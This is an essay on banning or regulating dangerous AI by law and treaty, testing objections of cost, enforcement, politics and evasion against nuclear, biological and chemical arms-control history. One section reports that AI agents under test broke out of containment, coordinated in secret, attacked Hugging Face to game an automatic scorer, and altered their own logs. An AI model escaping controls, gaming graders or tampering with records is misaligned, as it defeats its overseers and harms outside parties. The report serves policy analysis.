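# Stopping unsafe AI by law and treaty: the objections of cost, enforcement and politics, and the evidence on them

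## The argument for binding rules on AI, and four objections

Since about 2023, researchers, politicians and campaign groups have proposed laws and treaties to stop companies and states from building the most dangerous kinds of AI. They are concerned about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given time and the companies that build them. They most fear superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task.

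The best-known demand is the Statement on Superintelligence, organised in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists among the signatories Hinton, an AI pioneer, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Critics of such proposals object that the rules would cost too much, that nobody could enforce them, that no government would pass them, or that the strongest actors would evade them.

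### What eliminating unsafe AI could mean

An AI system is unsafe if its developer cannot show that it will stay under human control, or cannot stop people from using it for mass harm. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the treaty proposals and found disagreement over who must prove what. Righetti wants tests that would persuade policymakers beyond doubt that a model is dangerous. Miotti and Wasil, who drafted their own treaty, want developers to supply positive evidence of safety. Proving safety is a far heavier burden, because nobody yet knows how to build a test that certifies a model as safe. The UK's AI Security Institute admits that its own tests cannot do this. If a legislature put the burden on developers today, a licensing scheme might amount to a ban on the most capable systems.

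A government can try to prevent anyone from building unsafe AI, or it can allow the building and ban certain uses. Diplomats have spent years negotiating a ban on the use of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. In November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva agreed to work on a possible accord until 2028 but committed nobody to binding rules, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States. Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. A ban on use also leaves the system in existence, so every later owner has to obey it, while a ban on building has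 to be enforced inside laboratories and data centres.

Lawmakers can pursue either goal in several ways. Under licensing and audit, a company must satisfy a regulator before it trains or releases a model, and outside auditors check the model and the company's security. Scholefield and colleagues would give an international network of safety institutes the power to pause development. Liability makes a company pay for harm after it has caused it. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants criminal liability for executives as well, and sets out his programme in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026).

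A compute threshold applies a rule to any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, measured as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for models "with systemic risk" at 10^25 FLOP. The lowest threshold in the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues collected is 10^21 FLOP, ten thousand times lower. Any fixed threshold becomes outdated, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute.

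Export controls forbid the sale of listed goods to listed buyers abroad, or require a license for it. They usually target advanced chips, but in 2026 the Trump administration used them to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, according to a June 2026 essay in Persuasion by Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI. A national ban would make the technology illegal in one country. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). A treaty would bind states to impose the same limits at home, and researchers have already drafted one for a halt, a binding stop to the development of more capable AI. The lawyers Koh and Walton think the AI companies' own warnings make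 international legal work urgent (*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, 2026).

### Why developers might not restrain themselves

The first argument for law is that a company that builds a risky AI system collects the profit if all goes well, but if it goes badly, much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product and had no say in building it. Economists make the same argument for regulating pollution, and on its own it would justify ordinary national rules.

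A further claim is that a developer cannot fix the problem by being careful, because it would lose ground to the others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team receives a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The probability that the winner's AI works is equal to the winner's safety level, and if the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster. Teams also have a degree of "enmity", from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

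A team that trims its precautions slightly raises both its chance of winning and its risk of ruin. The teams keep trimming until the two effects balance. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, capability varies over the same range as safety, and enmity is at its maximum, the formula gives two teams a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and four races in five end in disaster. If the enmity between two teams falls by half, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

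These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody can measure enmity or how much speed a company gains from each precaution it drops. In the model, the teams suffer from the disaster too and run the risk anyway, so warning them about it may not be enough. They take the fewest risks when they know nothing of one another's capabilities. This is awkward for supporters of inspection, because inspectors who told each side how close its rival was, without any binding limit on either, could make the race worse. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements that would move the teams off the equilibrium.

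Proponents therefore conclude that a rule must bind every serious competitor. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational for each side only if it is sufficiently sure that the other is constrained too. Scholefield and colleagues report two further reasons why researchers prefer international rules to domestic ones: the harms cross borders, and so does the supply chain for AI hardware, so checking compliance takes more than one state.

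This last step is weaker than it looks, at least for the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones, and thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow so closely by learning from American models and copying methods that already work. If American developers slow down, Chinese developers have less to copy, so on that estimate the United States could regulate alone and lose only part of its lead. The argument applies to pacing (slowing frontier development to agreed limits) and to delays before release. It is much harder to apply to a long halt by one country, because a lead of some months would run out.

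### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 AI agents under test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks by itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how it happened. The agents were working on a cybersecurity exam, some of whose problems may have no solution. They got round the controls that kept them off the internet. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, but they turned an internal file service into a message board. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it puts on its public products.

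At OpenAI's request, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the events of July 7 to 13. They counted about 1,200 agents on the board and 70,000 messages, and found that about 700 agents joined the attack (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The agents already had a way to produce the exam's answers. They went into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers. They also altered the logs of their own actions. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until July 20.

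Other events of the year point the same way. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had also got into other companies' systems and that OpenAI had failed to act on signs of trouble weeks earlier. In April Anthropic held back its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Miotti, who campaigns for a ban, wrote in Persuasion that the head of the US National Security Agency had confirmed that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours, though this account is second-hand.

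Not everyone accepts that the danger is large. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Hindustan Times that the breach was mainly a public-relations story that OpenAI uses to advertise the power of its products to investors and regulators. In *Primarily a PR story* he adds that defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses, and that he expects computer systems to become more secure, if anything. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, objects to the word "hacking" on the grounds that OpenAI had not restricted the agents properly and they followed a logical path to an outside server. Marcus, in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, takes a middle view. He says the agents were trying to cheat on a test and had no grand goal of their own, but he expects more such incidents and calls this one a wake-up call.

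The sceptics are right that the breach is not evidence of superintelligence, let alone of a threat to human survival. But Higgins's complaint about poor containment supports the case for rules as much as it weakens it. A developer that takes a week to discover that its agents have attacked another company has not shown that its system will stay under human control. The publicity theory fits poorly with the findings of METR and Redwood, although OpenAI chose the dates they could examine. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a law on the sale or use of AI might not have covered it.

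### The four objections

The cost objection is that binding rules would destroy more value than they protect. It covers both compliance cost, which is what a regulated company spends to obey, and the benefits society would forgo, which are much larger and vaguer. Trump raised this objection at the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. VOA reported that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and rules that would "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology".

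The enforcement objection is that nobody could detect violations in time. *Silly* (2026), a polemical blog post, argues that even 1950s instruments could detect a nuclear test, whereas developers can train and test AI behind firewalls, on machines with no outside connection. It raises the serious question of how the United States would detect a violation before China used the results against it.

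A separate, political objection is that legislatures and governments might refuse to adopt or keep a rule even if it were affordable and enforceable. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a slowdown, but he said of a joint US-Chinese speed limit on AI progress, "I think that's going to be very difficult", because of the military incentives (quoted in *Silly*). Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* replies to a related doubt, that even if a pause is feasible in principle, there is little hope of sustaining it while the United States and China fear falling behind each other.

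Another objection is that powerful actors would evade a binding rule. It would restrain the weak but miss the few companies and states that matter most, which could stay outside it or break it without fear of punishment. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accepts much of this. He argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and concludes that the United States must be ready to use what he calls the threat of throttling to encourage a mutual deal.

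### When obeying pays

A little arithmetic helps to keep these objections apart. Suppose that breaking a rule brings an actor a gain G if nobody notices and a loss L if somebody catches it, which happens with probability p. Obeying brings zero. Cheating is then worth (1 − p)G − pL on average, and obeying pays when

p > G / (G + L).

If G = 4 and L = 16, in arbitrary units, the threshold is 4/20, so the actor breaks even at a one-in-five chance of detection. If the actor is too powerful for anyone to punish much, so that L = 1, the threshold rises to 4/5.

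| Case | G | L | Obeying pays when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary violator | 4 | 16 | 0.20 |
| Enforcement: developers can hide the work | 4 | 16 | 0.20, but the real p may be lower |
| Evasion: the violator is too powerful to punish | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Cost: obeying means giving up twice as much | 8 | 16 | 0.33 |
| Politics: governments adopt no penalty | 4 | 0 | 1.00, so never |

Another objection is that binding rules on AI could not be enforced. Miotti replies in *Persuasion* that frontier AI needs chips that come almost entirely from one Taiwanese manufacturer, and data centres that draw as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite pictures. He concedes that better algorithms and smaller hardware could make monitoring impossible, possibly within a few years. If he is right, the chance of enforcing the rules is high now but falling.

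Evasion lowers L, the loss from being caught, and Aguirre's demand that countries shut non-compliant companies out of their markets is meant to raise it. If such measures raised the powerful actor's loss from 1 to 6, the detection rate needed would drop from 0.8 to 0.4. The cost objection concerns G, the gain from cheating, because a violator can take whatever benefits a rule makes others give up. Cost also matters outside the formula, since a rule that deterred everyone could still have costs greater than its benefits. Political feasibility determines whether penalties and inspections exist at all, and a weakened law lowers both L and p, the detection rate.

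So far G has included only gains, but a violator that fears the technology must also subtract the loss it expects from a disaster. Suppose success is still worth 4 to it and a disaster would be a loss of 36. If it puts the chance of disaster at one in twenty, G falls to 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 36 = 2, and the powerful actor's threshold falls from 0.8 to about 0.67. At one chance in ten, G is zero, and the violator has no reason to cheat even if nobody is watching. Miotti relies on this when he writes that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building something that could overpower every government. Armstrong and colleagues find the same effect in their race, where the second team stops cutting precautions once the leader is far enough ahead, because winning no longer makes up for the extra risk.

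The effect depends on two conditions. First, the violator must think that its own restraint prevents the disaster. If it expects a rival to build the system anyway, it faces much the same danger whether it cheats or not, and fear reduces G only slightly. Second, it must believe in the danger. Trump called the technology "almost completely good" in remarks reported by VOA, and for a government with that view G stays close to 4.

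## Nuclear weapons: an agreement among rivals

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. The idea came from a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Its expert panel, headed by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, did not believe inspectors could police national atomic industries. The panel wanted a new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread the plants over several countries so that no country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme relied on openness and US-Soviet cooperation rather than quick punishment.

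President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and Baruch made its terms stricter. He told the UN's atomic energy commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). He demanded swift punishment for violators, which no Security Council veto could block, and a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. The United States would hand over its bombs last. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with every state destroying its bombs within three months. The veto would stay, and each country would punish its own violators. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, but it failed because the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

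### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the Baruch Plan's failure overdetermined because many things worked against an agreement at once. One obstacle was the order of the steps. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining chips, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the plan asked it to give up both before the United States decided whether to proceed.

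Inspection was a harder problem, because monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American bombers where to strike. Stalin also opposed foreign inspectors, and after Hiroshima he had committed himself to building a Soviet bomb. Many American officials saw little need for a deal because they expected their monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have helped, but they list equal military strength on the two sides among the few circumstances that might have.

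Salib's claim that China will not sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place has a precedent. The Soviet Union was behind in 1946, and Baruch's terms would have held it there while the Americans kept their bombs. The episode offers proponents of binding rules more support against the political objection. Ten months after Hiroshima, an American government had made it official policy to hand its most powerful weapon to an international body, which would have sounded absurd a year earlier. But the support was shallow. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda by the middle of 1946.

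### The spread that forecasters expected

With no agreement in place, most experts expected nearly every country that could build the bomb to do so. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) surveyed American intelligence estimates and independent forecasts from the start of the nuclear age. The table compares some of these predictions with what happened.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
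| US intelligence, 1957 | Canada, France and Sweden could produce weapons within ten years | France tested a bomb in 1960; the other two never built one |
| National Planning Association, 1960 | Twelve countries could build plutonium bombs within five years | Of the twelve, only France and China had tested a bomb by 1965 |
| Robert McNamara, US defense secretary, 1963 | Eight new nuclear powers within ten years | China and Israel by 1973; India and South Africa later |
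| President Kennedy, 1963 | 15 to 25 new nuclear states by the 1970s | Nine nuclear states in all today |

The nine nuclear-armed states are the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa would be a tenth, but it dismantled its weapons and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Scheinman (2021) calls it the only nation to have built the bomb and given it up.

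American analysts underestimated how soon a determined rival could build a bomb. A CIA report issued five days before the first Soviet test, in August 1949, still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date. Analysts also expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium. But they greatly overestimated how many other countries would build bombs, which Yusuf attributes to a habit of treating the ability to build a bomb as if it were a decision to build one.

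The treaty accounts for at most part of the gap between forecast and outcome, since the forecasts were poor to begin with. In 1962 two British writers, Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, looked at the political mood in ten capable countries as well as at their technology. They judged eight to be non-nuclear in outlook, and six of those eight never built a bomb. So six years before the treaty opened for signature, careful observers could already see that most capable states did not want nuclear weapons. But moods can change, and after China's test in 1964 Beaton himself became pessimistic and wrote of 32 potential nuclear states by 1995.

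### The bargain of 1968

Although the two superpowers had failed to agree on their own bombs, they could agree that other countries should have none. New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* traces the outline of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) to an Irish resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1961. Under it, states with the bomb would not pass it on and states without it would not acquire it. Serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965, and the treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970.

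The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) divides its members into two groups. The five countries that had tested a nuclear bomb by 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but promise to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, with no deadline. All other members renounce the bomb and accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, and in return they get help with civilian nuclear power. According to *Is the NPT unraveling?*, the disarmament pledge was necessary because few people thought that the rest of the world would renounce the bomb indefinitely while five countries kept it.

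Many governments resented these terms, although about 190 states eventually signed the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* mentions Argentina among the critics. According to a review of newer historical work for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, the United States and the Soviet Union colluded because each wanted to keep the bomb from friends and enemies alike, and it is unclear whether either took its own treaty duties seriously.

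### How safeguards work

The IAEA's checks, called safeguards, resemble the audit of a bank. A state first declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. Plant operators weigh and sample the material and keep accounts, and inspectors take measurements of their own and install seals and cameras. At intervals the operator takes stock, and the agency works out

unexplained difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

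The difference is almost never exactly zero, because every measurement contains some error, so inspectors have to decide when it is too large to be measurement error alone. Suppose a plant handles 1,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with a standard error of 1%, or 10 kg. The agency treats 8 kg as enough for one bomb. If it accepts a false alarm one time in twenty, it must set its alarm at about 16.5 kg, and the theft of 8 kg will then trigger the alarm only about one time in five. With that chance of being caught, a thief who stood to lose four times as much from exposure as he gained from the theft would just break even. Cameras and more frequent stocktaking improve the chance of detection, but accounting alone cannot protect a large plant.

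If something looks wrong, inspectors ask for an explanation and can request access to other sites. If a state refuses, the agency's 35-country Board of Governors can find it in breach and refer the case to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can require all UN members to impose sanctions.

North Korea went through the whole sequence, but governments could not agree on a lasting remedy. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but chemical analysis of the inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times. The agency asked to see two waste sites, North Korea refused, and the Board referred the case to the Security Council in 1993. The Council imposed no sanctions at that point, and a separate deal with the United States froze the known plants only until 2002.

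Basic safeguards also cover only what a state chooses to declare. Carl Robichaud, who has funded nuclear security work for more than a decade, writes in Asterisk that in the 1990s the agency learned of secret plutonium extraction by Romania and North Korea and a covert weapons programme in Iraq. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more data and quicker access, but the protocol applies only in the 140 or so states that have accepted it.

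Nuclear safeguards are cheap. The agency's regular budget for them was roughly €150 million a year in the early 2020s. Robichaud puts the cost of training a leading AI model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so a year of nuclear inspection for the whole world probably costs less than training one such model. Inspectors' wages are therefore a weak basis for the cost objection to AI rules.

### Did the treaty restrain anyone?

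A state that never wanted nuclear weapons loses nothing by signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty may simply have recorded decisions that governments had already made. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tested this possibility in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then matched members with non-members that were similar on this estimate and on other variables. In the matched sample, the chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, which is more than 80% lower.

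The method works only if the variables capture how much each government wanted the bomb. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, questions whether any data can do this, because governments hide their interest in the bomb. Some treaty members never wanted it, some wanted it but signed under pressure, and some had a later government that regretted signing but found leaving too conspicuous. The treaty restrained only the last two groups, but all three look the same in the data. There are also so few nuclear programmes that recoding a handful can overturn a result. Of 13 quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

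CSIS still regards the 2016 estimate as the most credible available because only a quite large omitted factor could reverse it. That seems fair, but a smaller one could still have inflated the estimate. The treaty probably did restrain some states, but the 80% figure is too uncertain to rely on.

A rival explanation is that both superpowers protected their allies on condition that the allies did without the bomb. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, stresses American sanctions. Reviewers of his book for ISSF explain that the effect of sanctions is hard to observe because a leader who expects them may never start a programme. The treaty could have mattered as well, because inspectors gave the powerful states early warning of a breach and the treaty gave them a rule to enforce.

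They also strengthened the rule slowly. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". After India tested a device in 1974, exporting countries listed goods that they would sell only under safeguards and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. The Additional Protocol came only after the discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991. Robichaud concludes that supporters of AI regulation should not despair if the first rules are weak. That lesson is reasonable for anyone who expects AI to develop over decades, but close to useless for Miotti, who thinks that monitoring could become impossible within a few years.

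### The states outside the rules

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. India's 1974 test broke a promise to keep its programme peaceful, and Washington "blinked", according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Should We Walk Away from the NPT or Double Down*. North Korea joined the treaty, cheated, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The same article criticises the United States for not punishing it for leaving. But CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that North Korea is the only country to have withdrawn, and that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards.

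Iran is the hardest case, because its government stayed in the treaty while coming close to the bomb. The IAEA's Board referred it to the Security Council in 2006, and years of sanctions led to a 2015 deal that capped its uranium enrichment. The United States left the deal in 2018, and from 2021 Iran enriched uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. In June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites soon afterwards. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer verify where about 440 kg of the 60% uranium was. UN sanctions returned that September.

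Detection mostly worked in Iran's case. Over two decades, the powers that wanted to stop Iran's nuclear program tried sanctions, a negotiated cap and finally bombing, which left inspectors knowing less than before. An AI treaty that relied on force as a last resort would run the same risk, and the threat of force against a nuclear-armed violator such as China would hardly be believable.

The five recognised powers kept their weapons. At the end of the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 between them, by Robichaud's count. Later agreements brought the numbers down. The last, New START, took effect in 2011. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and let each side inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in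 Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. No binding limit on the two largest arsenals replaced it.

Even so, CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, judges that the United States and other countries have been "relatively successful" at preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They have done much better at this than at disarmament.

### Was the exemption a flaw or the price?

The NPT let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and nearly all the others signed. Sceptics of AI treaties can fairly say that the nuclear rules restricted weaker countries while exempting the strongest, but nobody has shown how to get the treaty on other terms. Baruch and Gromyko had each proposed rules that would eventually have disarmed everyone, and neither got an agreement. The exemption seems to have been necessary to get the treaty, which was still worth having because every additional nuclear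 state is another government that might use the bomb or lose control of it.

Whether a similar bargain would make sense for AI depends on which danger it is meant to prevent. If the worry is that small states or criminal groups will use powerful models for mass harm, an agreement that stopped everyone except American and Chinese companies could remove a good part of the danger. If the worry is that a developer will lose control of superintelligence, the danger comes mostly from the leading companies, and exempting them would leave most of it in place. A halt would therefore have to bind the same states that the NPT allowed to keep their nuclear weapons.

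The closer precedents for a halt are therefore the Baruch Plan and New START. Under New START, two hostile powers accepted equal limits and let foreign officers into their bases, which shows that rivals can sometimes verify each other's restraint. But the treaty lasted only while both wanted it. Paul Scharre, a writer on military technology whose work appears in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, argues that fear of retaliation in kind deters violations more than treaties do, and that arms control was easier when only two great powers mattered. The second point is mildly encouraging for AI, where the United States and China lead. The first is less encouraging, because retaliating in kind against a country that breaks a halt would mean building the same dangerous system.

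### Kilograms and chips

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes special plants that inspectors can monitor. Robichaud, like Miotti, sees compute as the likely equivalent bottleneck in AI, but he adds that it is hard to tell whether people are using the machines for good or harm.

The treaty allows enrichment for peaceful purposes, so a country can legally come within a short step of a weapon. But inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched. Most power stations use fuel enriched to about 5%, and weapons generally use about 90%. Inspectors cannot tell by measuring a chip whether it has trained a medical model or a dangerous one, so proposals to track AI chips also need some way to check how their owners use them. The compute needed for a given AI ability also keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays roughly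 constant.

The other difference is that states would give up more by halting AI than most did by forgoing nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that extra warheads add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, and they see no such plateau in AI. They also contrast the early nuclear industry, which governments owned and paid for, with AI, which private companies develop and sell throughout the economy. For most countries the bomb had little military or political use, and Sweden and Japan renounced it while keeping their nuclear power stations. A country that joined an AI halt would give up the next version of a product that its companies already sell, so both the companies and the government would be tempted to cheat.

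## Biological and chemical weapons: treaties with and without inspection

Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. Work on biological and chemical weapons is harder to identify, because a laboratory that develops vaccines has much of what a weapons laboratory needs, and a government could convert many ordinary chemical plants to military use. States have still banned both kinds of weapon outright. Unlike the NPT, neither ban exempts the great powers, so in that respect both are closer precedents for a halt on AI.

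The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors to check that members comply, only a handful of support staff in Geneva. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an agency for this, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with about 500 staff in The Hague.

### The Soviet programme

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. At about the same time, the Soviet government decided to build a large programme around new biotechnology, as Zilinskas (2016) recounts in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*. The Soviet Union still signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and ratified it in 1975. It had long refused foreign inspectors, and Western governments, which saw little military use in germ weapons, did not insist on them. A member that suspected another of cheating could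 complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Much of the Soviet work on biological weapons took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that the government set up soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. By some estimates, the programme employed up to 65,000 people at dozens of secret sites. Some Soviet officials may have thought they were matching the Americans. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes an American deception campaign of the late 1960s that falsely hinted at a secret US programme. The campaign may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the United States had never stopped developing biological weapons. Inspections in America might have corrected that belief, though a government that wanted the weapons could have ignored the findings.

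In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 64 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the United States suspected a weapons plant but could not prove it. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, notes that President Boris Yeltsin eventually admitted that an accident at a military laboratory had caused the outbreak. The breakthrough came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The United States and Britain protested formally in May 1990. According to a University of Maryland presentation (2019), Victor Karpov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, told the official who brought him the draft reply, "I know that none of what is written here is true." The History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes internal papers showing that the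 top leadership debated the cover-up.

Western experts toured several Biopreparat sites in 1991 and left convinced they had seen a weapons programme. In September 1992 Russia agreed to open its non-military biological sites at any time. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported only that working groups would consider mutual visits to military sites, and those visits never took place. Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012), in *The Soviet biological weapons program*, conclude that Mikhail Gorbachev tried to end the programme but that the United States and Britain never got clear evidence that he succeeded. Russia denies having biological weapons or doing illegal work on them, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

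So the Soviet Union ran a huge illegal programme for about fourteen years before a well-placed witness exposed it, and then faced few consequences. Britain and the United States kept most of their complaints private because they wanted Gorbachev's help on larger matters. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, sees this as part of an American habit of avoiding action on violations so as to protect negotiations. In the formula for when a state benefits from obeying, both the chance of detection and the loss from it were close to zero.

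### The inspection protocol that failed

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to add verification. The chairman's compromise text of April 2001 would have made states declare the sites easiest to divert to weapons work. According to NTI, it would also have allowed random visits to declared sites and challenge investigations, in which inspectors would pursue a specific accusation. Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that when the talks resumed in July, over 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states supported using the text as the basis for a decision. The United States rejected the text on July 25.

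Ambassador Donald Mahley explained the US objections to the protocol in a speech reprinted in the International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001). His main objection was the number of sites. For economic reasons, the most worrying ingredients of chemical weapons are made at a limited number of recognisable plants. A treaty can require states to declare all of these plants, which makes any undeclared one suspicious. But almost any biological facility of reasonable size could do weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of them, perhaps tens of thousands. Mahley argued that inspectors would see a random sample of a nearly random list of sites, mostly in countries with nothing to hide.

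As a hypothetical example, suppose a country has 10,000 capable laboratories, declares 500 of them, and receives 50 random visits a year to those it declared. If a secret weapons laboratory is as likely as any other to be on the list, inspectors have one chance in 200 of entering it in a given year. Obeying the treaty is then the better choice only if the loss from exposure is more than 199 times the gain from cheating. If the government leaves the laboratory off the list, random visits will never reach it.

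Mahley also argued that visits could expose drug companies' trade secrets and American defences against germ attack. He claimed that even the most intrusive inspections possible would not produce reliable information. The 1991 tour of Soviet sites counts against this claim, but the visitors had Pasechnik's account to guide them. Random visits would probably have achieved little, as Mahley said, but challenge investigations that followed up good intelligence might have achieved a lot more.

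People still disagree about who was to blame for the protocol's failure. Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, report that the United States was the only country at the talks that did not support the protocol. They also cite Elisa Harris, who coordinated biological weapons policy for President Clinton and wrote that his administration would have accepted the text. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, thinks the talks would have stalled anyway because some states wanted all along to weaken the convention. Mahley had complained that some delegations were trying to use the protocol to abolish export controls.

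Ward may be right that more haggling lay ahead, but what the United States did later that year suggests it was not just impatient with a bad draft. At the review conference in December, it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate altogether, and the Arms Control Association reports that no other country wanted this. The proposal came on the last afternoon, and according to the Acronym Institute, the conference broke off without finishing its work. Members reopened the question of verification in a new working group in 2022, but the convention still has no inspectors.

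### How the chemical treaty works

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members. Each member must declare any chemical weapons it holds, any factories that made them, and the civilian plants that make or use chemicals on three lists. The lists rank chemicals by danger and by how much industry needs them.

OPCW inspectors then carry out routine inspections, watching weapons being destroyed and visiting a selection of the civilian plants (about 240 a year before the pandemic) to check that each matches its declaration. The whole agency costs roughly €80 million a year, even less than nuclear safeguards.

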